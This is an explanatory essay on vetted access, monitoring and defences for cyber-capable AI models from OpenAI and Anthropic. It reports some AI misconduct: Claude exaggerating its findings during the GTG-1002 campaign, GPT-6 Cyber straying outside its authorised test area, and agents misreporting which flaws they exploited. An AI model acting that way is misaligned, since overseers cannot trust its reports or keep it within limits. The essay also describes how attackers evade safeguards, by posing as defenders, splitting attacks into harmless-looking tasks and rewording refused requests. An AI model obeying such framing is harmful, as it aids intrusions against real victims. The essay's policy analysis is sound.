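Checking a customer's identity does little if someone else can take over the account. Attackers can often do this by *phishing*, tricking the owner into typing a password into a fake login page. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to have protection against phishing. From September, every individual in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login. Organisations had been able to attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

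Hardware keys make it much harder to steal an account remotely, but they don't stop an approved user from misusing the model or lending the key to someone who wants to misuse it.

Both companies also limit zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests and outputs. Some businesses want this to protect confidential code, but it makes misuse harder to detect and investigate. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and their purpose. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention, and customers who already have zero data retention can use GPT‑6 Cyber only after setting up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing.

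In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use, and says that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They are meant to work with the company's other safeguards.

### Anthropic: from invited partners to open applications

Anthropic began by giving a small group of large technology and security firms a preview of Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic wanted firms responsible for critical software to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

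Glasswing had about 50 members at first. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic added around 150 more in June, all of which had to meet its security criteria. Even then, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities.

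A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, was free and served a wider group. It gave approved security workers looser safeguards on Anthropic's less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, published by Anthropic, told customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace where Anthropic could keep records.

On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes under the Cyber Verification Program's name, with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms, which were as follows in early December:

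| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
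| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, but by December an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for it. But Defense Access keeps many of the safeguards, so the researcher would not get everything the first Glasswing partners had. Those partners moved into Specialized Access and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, did not need new approval for the models they already used.

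The two companies' programmes look much more alike now than in April, because OpenAI has closed its upper tier to most individuals and Anthropic has opened its lowest tier to them.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a hospital group has a *red team* of six people who attack its own computers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, keeps refusing to help them write attack code, so the group applies for Red Team Access.

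One of the hospital's account administrators has to submit the application, using a hospital email address. The administrator verifies their identity with a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They also give the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and describe what the team does and how it will use Claude.

Next, the hospital has to prove that the team exists and does this work. It gives the team's name, leader and approximate size, and shows that the organisation has a security programme, for instance with a current certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also gives one piece of evidence of the team's skills or work, which can be a member's professional certificate, published research, or a redacted internal test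 report. If it applies as an operator of critical infrastructure, it adds its listing in an official register for its sector.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The hospital must then attest that it has several protections in place:

- logins that resist phishing
- accounts on the hospital's own email domain
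- devices that the hospital controls
- limits on outgoing network connections
- background checks
- replacement of *API keys* at least every seven days

An API key is a string of characters that works like a password, letting a program use the model. In Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, the two upper tiers require customers to turn off API keys entirely.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand was causing delays in December. If the hospital qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits. If Anthropic rejects the application, the hospital can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

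After approval, an administrator assigns the looser safeguards to a particular workspace or role, and can add only members of the team named in the application. In Claude Console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75. If the hospital exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down.

The approval covers work on the hospital's own systems. If the team wanted to test a neighbouring clinic's systems as a paid service, the hospital would need a second approval for external use. Anthropic aims to decide on these requests in about a week. Hospital staff would have to run Claude themselves and review the results before passing them on. The clinic could not send requests to the model or see its raw answers. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to internal work and has a separate partner programme for companies that serve outside customers.

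In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, flooding a service with traffic to make it unavailable, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

An application for Defense Access is much simpler. The applicant verifies their identity, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An organisation must also attest to basic account security, which until 15 December 2026 means a second login step and API keys that expire within seven days. From that date, the second step must resist phishing, and long-lived API keys are no longer allowed. Anthropic recommends replacing them with temporary credentials, which a program receives after proving its identity. These changes make approved accounts harder to steal but don't require further proof of the applicant's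 work or motives.

Specialized Access requires everything the hospital provided about its security controls, along with a single login system and managed devices with malware protection. The applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems, and must also list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough, so most hospitals would not qualify.

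### Testing the tiers

Anthropic tested how much its safeguards restrict users in each tier with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each challenge, giving 50 trials for each level of access. Help Net Security reported these results:

| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials that succeeded |
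|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Without approval, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded. They blocked none under Red Team Access, where 34 trials (68%) succeeded. That is close to the model's success rate without safeguards, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives as 67.6%.

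ETV Bharat reported that the results made Anthropic confident it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results are good evidence that the tiers differ as intended. An ordinary user who asks Opus 5.5 to carry out one of these operations will probably be blocked, while an approved red team probably will not be.

But the test did not measure whether the right people get approved. If a criminal group passed as a security firm and obtained Red Team Access, the safeguards would offer essentially no protection on tasks like these. They still block some particularly dangerous actions, such as deploying ransomware, but the ten challenges didn't trigger those blocks. The safety of Red Team Access therefore depends mostly on who gets approved and on what Anthropic notices afterwards.

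The four successes in 50 attempts (8%) under Defense Access also matter, because this tier has the simplest checks. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. That estimate could be too high, since all four successes might have come from one easy challenge, and Anthropic could suspend an account after a series of blocks. It could also be too low, because a patient attacker might reword requests or split an operation into harmless-looking parts.

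With only 50 trials, zero successes is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 6%, even if the trials are independent. Five attempts at the same challenge are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The reported results also cover only Opus 5.5, whereas every tier includes Mythos models, which are better at cyber operations.

Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from exceeding what a trustworthy user has permission to do. OpenAI tested for this by placing a vulnerable service outside the area that the model was supposed to attack. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without special safety instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber went outside that area in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for GPT‑5.6 Cyber. The article adds that outsiders have done little to verify OpenAI's claims about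 the model.

### Vetted access in biology

Approval for cybersecurity work does not extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards in place in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI reserves its cyber models for approved users and does the same with GPT‑Rosalind, a model for life-science research.

Vetting users for biology requires different evidence, since a hacking certificate doesn't show that someone works in a properly supervised laboratory. It may also require a stricter standard, because a single approved attacker might be enough to start a pandemic. In July 2026, *BioTIER* found that there was no general system for verifying scientists, and one restricted model falls far short of such a system.

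### What the programmes check

The cyber programmes check identity most thoroughly. They use photo documents, selfies and business registration to establish who is applying, and hardware keys to help ensure that the same person is still using the account. For organisations, though, these checks apply mainly to the applicant. The hospital gives Anthropic the name of its red team's leader and the approximate number of members, then decides which members to add, so Anthropic relies on the hospital's knowledge of its own staff.

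Anthropic requires stronger evidence of a legitimate role for higher levels of access. An individual applying for Defense Access must describe their security work, but the published requirements don't include any particular document as proof. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* described eligible researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities, which would be better evidence if Anthropic checks it. A hospital applying for Red Team Access must provide certificates, reports or other proof.

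Some of the proof Anthropic requires is fairly easy to obtain. A security firm can meet the role requirement with a single recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A criminal group capable of using the model well could probably find and report one flaw. A small firm without such a credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. This evidence takes longer to fake. Anthropic can still reject an applicant who meets the listed conditions.

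The companies judge reliability mostly by an organisation's security practices. They can enforce some of these directly. Anthropic, for example, keeps a workspace inactive until its settings are correct. They have to take others on trust, including the hospital's statement that it carries out background checks. Neither programme has anything like the continuing supervision that nuclear weapons staff receive, so the companies depend on employers to notice and report someone who becomes unreliable.

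The programmes do little to check whether users mean well. Background checks may reveal a criminal record, but the employer does them. Legal attestations give the companies grounds to remove someone who breaks the rules, and may deter people with a career to lose. The ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose stops only attackers who disclose that purpose. For Specialized Access, the US government could in principle consult intelligence that no company has, although Anthropic's terms do not say what the joint review involves.

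OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It makes sense to weigh this benefit as well as the risk that the applicant means harm, since a team protecting a widely used program can do more good with the same model than a hobbyist can. But a large potential benefit isn't evidence of good motives, and an employee of an important organisation may also have more opportunity to cause damage.

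## The case for containment and monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic can establish fairly well who an applicant is, but learn little about what the applicant wants. Supporters of containment and monitoring conclude that safety shouldn't depend on knowing people's intentions. They would limit what anyone can do with a technology and watch how people use it, since conduct, unlike intention, leaves evidence. For example, if a machine cannot make a dangerous pathogen, it doesn't matter whether the person using it is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

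These limits also apply to people an entry check would miss, such as a thief using an approved account or an employee who turns malicious a year after passing. They don't require anyone to prove a professional role, so a student with no employer to vouch for her can have the same access as a professor. Containment is most attractive when people can do the useful work without taking the dangerous product away.

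### Sealed assembler laboratories

In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1986) imagined an extreme case of this. He expected people to build *assemblers*, microscopic machines that would put molecules together into almost any product. Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves, and one that did so without limit in the open could be catastrophic. Drexler thought such a machine would be far simpler to design than a defence against it, so people would have to contain the technology during the dangerous period before they could defend against it.

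Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so his proposals are untested. One is the *limited assembler*, which would make only the products programmed into it, such as houses or toothbrushes, and would copy itself a fixed number of times or not at all. It would satisfy most consumers, but scientists and engineers would need to build things nobody had approved yet.

Drexler proposed the *sealed assembler laboratory*, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a home computer. The user moves a simulated arm on the screen, and a real arm inside the device copies the movement to move real molecules. The working space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Sensors, a small incendiary charge and a thick shell of diamond composite surround it. If somebody tries to break in, the sensors set off the charge, which destroys everything inside while the shell contains the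 heat and pressure.

Only information can leave the laboratory. Drexler thought people could safely build even aggressive self-copying machines inside, and he imagined children using the laboratories as construction sets. A user's useful design would go through a public safety review before limited assemblers could make it for the outside world. The review would assess the design without considering the designer's character.

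Sealed laboratories have a weakness, because a design for a dangerous machine is also information and can leave them too. The design is harmless as long as every assembler outside the laboratories is limited. But Drexler expected other groups to develop unrestricted assemblers eventually, and they could then build weapons already designed and tested in a sealed laboratory. He described sealed laboratories and limited assemblers as ways to gain time. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, which contains a later version of the proposal, likewise gives the main purpose of such rules as gaining time for protective technology.

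AI models have this weakness from the start, because their main product is information. Attack code leaves a model through the same channel as a repaired program, so the developer has to inspect the output as well as seal the system. Drexler also thought simple assemblers would be easy to contain because they would have no intelligence and would not be designed to escape. AI agents are harder to contain, and some have already left their test environments.

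### Structured access

The Foresight Institute's version of the sealed laboratory could be used remotely. A researcher in Texas could run experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine, whose operators would keep the work confidential and make sure that only information left the building. AI companies now offer their models in a similar way. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and made the case for it in *Structured Access*.

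A trained AI model is a file of numbers that a computer can run to do useful work. A developer who publishes the file lets people copy and inspect it as well as use it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet and receive answers. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

A developer could instead publish some of the information and withhold the rest, but Shevlane doubts that this can separate good uses from bad ones. Either users know too little to make the technology work or they know enough to do whatever they like with it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose creators at Microsoft worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who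 found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer also can't take information back or stop recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. *Use controls* govern what the system will do, for whom and for what purpose. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. For example, if users can download a model that refuses to write malware, they can retrain it until it stops refusing, but users of a hosted model have no copy to retrain.

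Researchers have proposed ways to protect downloaded models, for example by making them so sensitive to small changes that retraining ruins their performance. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle. Even if it succeeded, the developer could not directly see how people used the model.

A developer that hosts its model can log requests, limit their number, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI did some of this with GPT‑3, an early language model. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as writing spam. It judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it could see the requests and block users who broke them.

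Structured access can include screening users, which Shevlane counts among the use controls. Unlike with a download, the developer can reconsider a user's access after approving it. The main objection is that structured access gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

### The layers around a hosted model

The first layer of protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When this works, it takes little of users' time, but the model mostly has to rely on what they tell it. For example, it can't call an employer to confirm that a security test is real.

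In the next layer, classifiers check requests and answers. *Exchange classifiers* evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it. This helps when neither looks harmful alone, for example if a coded question is followed by a list of ingredients with no stated purpose.

Checking all traffic with a large classifier takes a lot of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a classifier that needs less computing power checks all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more capable one. The first stage can be a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the AI model as it processes text. The best probe resisted attacks better than a very small separate classifier, and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Combining probes with separate classifiers improved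 protection and reduced the computing power needed.

The researchers decided in advance to set the classifiers in these comparisons to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with AI. A developer can make a classifier stricter or looser, so a useful comparison measures how many attacks get through at a given refusal rate. The 0.1% is an average over users who mostly weren't asking about software flaws, so security workers could be refused far more often.

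Recent block rates for ordinary users are high, at least in developers' own tests, and reached 100% on Anthropic's ten cyber challenges. Fixed challenges are weaker evidence of how well blocking works against an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Refusing the flagged requests would be a nuisance to harmless users, but it would be absurd to ban 10,000 innocent customers a day.

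A second check can reduce the flagged exchanges to a number that a small team could read. If it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 81 harmful exchanges and about 100 harmless ones. This assumes that the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic because the first has already wrongly flagged every harmless exchange that the second receives.

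The remaining layers monitor whole accounts, which requires records of what customers do. An analyst who sees a hundred requests together may recognise an attack that no single request reveals. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators get leads from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They review what an account did and try to establish who is behind it. They ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. They also notify some victims and share information with the authorities and other companies.

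### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude to break into organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

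To persuade Claude to take part, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told it that it was helping with defensive testing. They had also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. This was a large-scale version of the decomposition attack that Wybitul describes.

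Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and using that code to get in, while the human's part took two to ten minutes.

The attack was eventually detected because it kept up such a fast pace for so long. At its busiest, the group's software sent several requests a second, which no human could do by hand. Over the ten days after the first detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

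By then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded, and the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, Claude had searched internal databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. There was also evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

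Monitoring helps explain why most of the 30 targets had no confirmed intrusion, but it is hard to say how much, because some attacks would have failed anyway. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic also couldn't see what the group did with tools other than Claude.

An identity check might have exposed the operators' story as false, since they had apparently offered no evidence for it. But a state intelligence service can set up a real company with real employees, so the next group could pass such a check. Monitoring would still have a chance of catching that group.

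### How much monitoring catches, and how soon

A monitor that only counted suspicious requests would have ranked GTG-1002 well below its real importance. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's actions with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that the researchers rated as low risk. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques into a nearly automatic operation.

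The type of request was more informative. Only 54 of the 832 accounts had used Claude for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network). Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Most of the others used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing ways to detect long automated operations.

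The 832 bans show that monitoring catches real attackers, but they don't show what share it catches, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. A developer can estimate its miss rate by having testers attack its system, or learn of misses later from victims. Both methods are incomplete, since testers may be less inventive than real attackers and victims may never find out.

The newer cases suggest that detection often comes after serious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied email records from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

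This group also had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and, if one had, rewrite the malware until it escaped detection. Attackers could test a provider's safeguards in the same way, rewording a request each time the model refuses. A provider can make this harder by recording suspicious behaviour without telling the user, but the user may get the harmful answer in the meantime. It makes sense to block the most dangerous requests immediately and watch ambiguous ones for longer.

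Monitoring also has to be fast. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. A ten-day investigation is far too slow to stop such a theft. Anthropic has added safeguards to its most capable models that block some activity, such as developing ransomware or copying data in bulk, as it happens. Even with extensive monitoring, the company still wants to know who some of its users are, and it sends riskier dual-use work to its programme for verified users.

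Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during this period and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, but the company's count would not include any attack it failed to notice.

Late detection helps much more against some harms than others. A company can change stolen passwords and shut out an intruder, and a ban can stop a criminal before the next victim. If somebody has already released a pathogen, finding their account may help to convict them but won't undo the release. Safeguards against the worst biological misuse therefore have to rely mostly on containment, which means refusing the information in time.

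### Preventive policing

A provider can monitor how a hosted model is used because every request passes through its servers. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where a nuclear weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery, no provider has that kind of access, so the only option left is to monitor people.

Bostrom uses the term *preventive policing* for watching people closely enough to stop them before they act. He argues that general protection against inventions of this kind would require real-time surveillance everywhere in the world. In some scenarios, this surveillance would have to be in place before the invention existed, because the first attacks would follow too quickly.

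His illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Hosted AI models have similar layers of classifiers, human review and enforcement, but the panopticon covers a person's whole life and nobody can opt out.

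Staffing may not be the main obstacle. If the software raised one false alarm per person per year, officers would have to review about 22 million alarms a day worldwide. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 230,000 people working eight-hour days. One false alarm per person per week would require about 12 million people.

Bostrom has serious reservations about such surveillance, which he warns could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control how other people live. He doesn't claim to have shown that the panopticon is desirable, because his argument leaves out other important considerations and depends on a hypothesis he regards as unproven. Narrower measures, such as monitoring staff in some biological laboratories, would give partial protection with far fewer drawbacks.

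He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. That seems right, but a society would have to decide before it knew whether the danger was real. It would definitely lose some privacy, and run a serious risk of tyranny, to protect itself against an invention that might never come.

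Drexler considered universal policing as a way to stop independent development of assemblers. He thought that if anything like a modern government ran it, it would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He also doubted that people would stay vigilant forever. The Foresight Institute's chapter adds that those who monitor others are often poorly monitored themselves.

### How barriers combine

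Few people propose relying on a single barrier, because adding a second can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose ten harmful users want access to a technology, and screening misses 10% of them, so one gets in on average. If monitoring then misses 10% of those who get in, an average of 0.1 succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10%, compared with 65% with either barrier alone.

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that monitoring is as likely to catch a harmful user who got past the screen as any other harmful user. In general, the expected number of successes is N × s × m, where N is the number of harmful users, s is the share the screen misses, and m is the share of those that monitoring then misses. If monitoring misses half of those who got past the screen, the expected number rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If it misses all of them,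 the number is 1, the same as with screening alone.

Screening and safeguards are unlikely to fail independently when passing the screen also loosens the safeguards, as it does under vetted access. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Under Red Team Access, Anthropic's safeguards blocked none of the test trials, so an attacker who passes the screen for that access also escapes much of the protection the safeguards provide.

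An applicant whom OpenAI or Anthropic rejects can usually keep using the ordinary models, but the calculation so far assumes that anyone the screen catches gets no access. The table compares four arrangements for the same ten harmful users. In the last two, monitoring misses half of the approved harmful users.

| Arrangement | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has ordinary access, with monitoring | 1 | 65% |
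| Only approved users have access, with the same monitoring | 0.1 | 10% |
| Only approved users have access, with looser safeguards | 0.5 | 40% |
| Approved users have looser safeguards, and everyone else has ordinary access | 1.4 | 78% |

The last row is closest to the present cyber programmes, and it allows more misuse than having no screen. Nine rejected users face the ordinary safeguards, which miss 0.9 of them on average, and the one approved user adds 0.5. The percentages are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. If rejected users keep ordinary access, a tier with weaker safeguards can only add to the misuse, unless approval also brings closer supervision. Such a tier is justified only if approved defenders prevent more harm than the extra attackers cause.

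Attackers who can get past screening may also be good at evading monitoring. Somebody with the patience to build a convincing professional record can probably also work slowly enough to avoid attention. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 cases claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting software flaws to two of the companies he attacked, and a screener might accept a record like that as evidence. Once a user has been approved to attack computer systems professionally, requests for attack code no longer look out of place.

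Theft can also defeat both barriers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys to AI services from their victims' software suppliers, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key can belong to a respectable customer who would pass screening and whose past use would give a monitor little reason for suspicion.

A single mistake can turn off several protections. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had disabled two of the three barriers, blocking and logging. The third, vetting of contractors by outside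 vendors, was weak because many vendors had no screening that could stop even a less capable attacker. Without logs, it is also difficult to find out whether anyone misused this access.

Drexler's advice on reliable machines applies here. Duplicate parts are of little use if they share a fatal flaw, so he recommended parts with different designs. To connect two islands reliably, he wrote, engineers should build a second bridge of a different design some distance away, and add a tunnel, a ferry and airports, rather than just adding more cables to one bridge.

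An AI company could follow this advice by giving blocking and logging separate controls, so that one wrong setting couldn't disable both. It could also have some investigators review accounts without knowing which are approved, and keep certain blocks in place for everyone, as Anthropic does for ransomware. Screening can also improve monitoring if the provider uses what it learns. A hospital that applies for Red Team Access has to say whose systems it will test. If someone then uses its account to attack a bank, the provider has a reason to intervene that it wouldn't have with an anonymous user.

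## The case for building defences

Screening, containment and monitoring aim to stop harmful users before they cause damage. Supporters of defensive measures expect some of those users to gain access eventually, because a spy may steal the technology or a less careful developer may release something similar without restrictions. They think the lasting remedy is to make the world less vulnerable to misuse.

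The earlier formula for combined barriers, N × s × m, multiplied the number of harmful users (N) by the shares that screening (s) and monitoring (m) miss. Defensive measures add another factor, d, the share of the remaining attacks that still do serious damage. With ten harmful users and s, m and d each at 10%, the expected number of seriously damaging attacks is 0.01. If somebody then publishes an unrestricted version of the technology, screening and monitoring stop nobody, so s and m rise to 100%. The expected number rises to 1, but without defences it would be 10.

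Many defences also work whatever the cause of the danger. Clean indoor air reduces infections whether a terrorist released the virus, a laboratory leaked it or it came from bats.

### From active shields to adaptation buffers

Drexler wanted sealed laboratories to gain time for developing what he called *active shields*. These would be microscopic machines that patrol the environment, much as white blood cells patrol the body, and destroy dangerous self-copying machines. Because opponents would design weapons specifically to beat the shields, Drexler proposed that engineers build both inside sealed laboratories and keep testing them against each other until they knew what a reliable defence required. Nobody has built such a shield. If someone did, it would be powerful, so people would have to trust whoever controlled it.

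Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* generalises the idea of preparing defences first. Under this principle, people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Ideally the protection comes before the danger, and otherwise it should follow as soon as possible. Bostrom would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The principle is harder to apply to a technology such as DNA synthesis, which helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

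Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He put more weight than Bostrom on speeding up defence and on who would control it. He prefers defences that don't require a central authority to decide who is trustworthy, such as air filters, which protect everyone in the room. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin added emergency measures to restrict AI in case it advances too quickly for defences to keep up. One was the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

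The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) set out a detailed plan for pandemics in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. He expected that thousands of people would become able to start one, and asked what would keep society running if some of them did. Delaying misuse, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, is only the first part of his plan. The other two are to detect new outbreaks early and to prevent nearly all infections.

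In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should prepare for a dangerous AI capability in the time between the first system that has it and its wide availability. She calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. The first developer to reach the capability usually spends a great deal, but the cost then falls and others follow. Toner thinks trying to keep the capability scarce forever would probably fail and would require very intrusive controls. On this view, restricting access is useful mainly because defenders can prepare in the meantime.

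AI companies now use similar reasoning. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Project Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time".

### How a software flaw gets fixed

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link. An attacker who obtained an old link could potentially reset the password and take over the account.

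Finding the suspicious code is only the *discovery* stage. Somebody then has to *verify* that an old link works and that this matters for security. The program's maintainers write a *patch*, for instance one that makes each link expire after one use, and publish a new version. Finally, every organisation that runs the old version has to *install* the new one. Until it does, it is still vulnerable, and may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the two versions to see what changed.

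AI can now find software flaws very quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI used a team of AI agents to search for flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, which runs Android phones and much of the world's cloud computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most, and another found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours.

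Verification took longer, as other agents spent 30 hours trying to trigger each flaw on isolated machines. They succeeded with 1,724 of them. Further agents then wrote working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, each of which could give an ordinary user complete control of the computer. The agents' reports weren't always reliable. In an earlier test, human reviewers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI added an independent check, and its researchers review every attack and patch before anything goes to the Linux developers.

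Many open-source projects don't have staff for this. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that in February his project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, after people had flooded it with AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Better tools then brought large numbers of accurate reports, which were even more work. Many describe a real error that has no effect on security, and several people may report the same one. Each report takes hours or days to assess, though the fix is usually quick once a maintainer confirms the problem.

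Installing a patch can take longer than all the other stages combined. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These companies run computers for other organisations, so their customers are exposed too. Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes within minutes.

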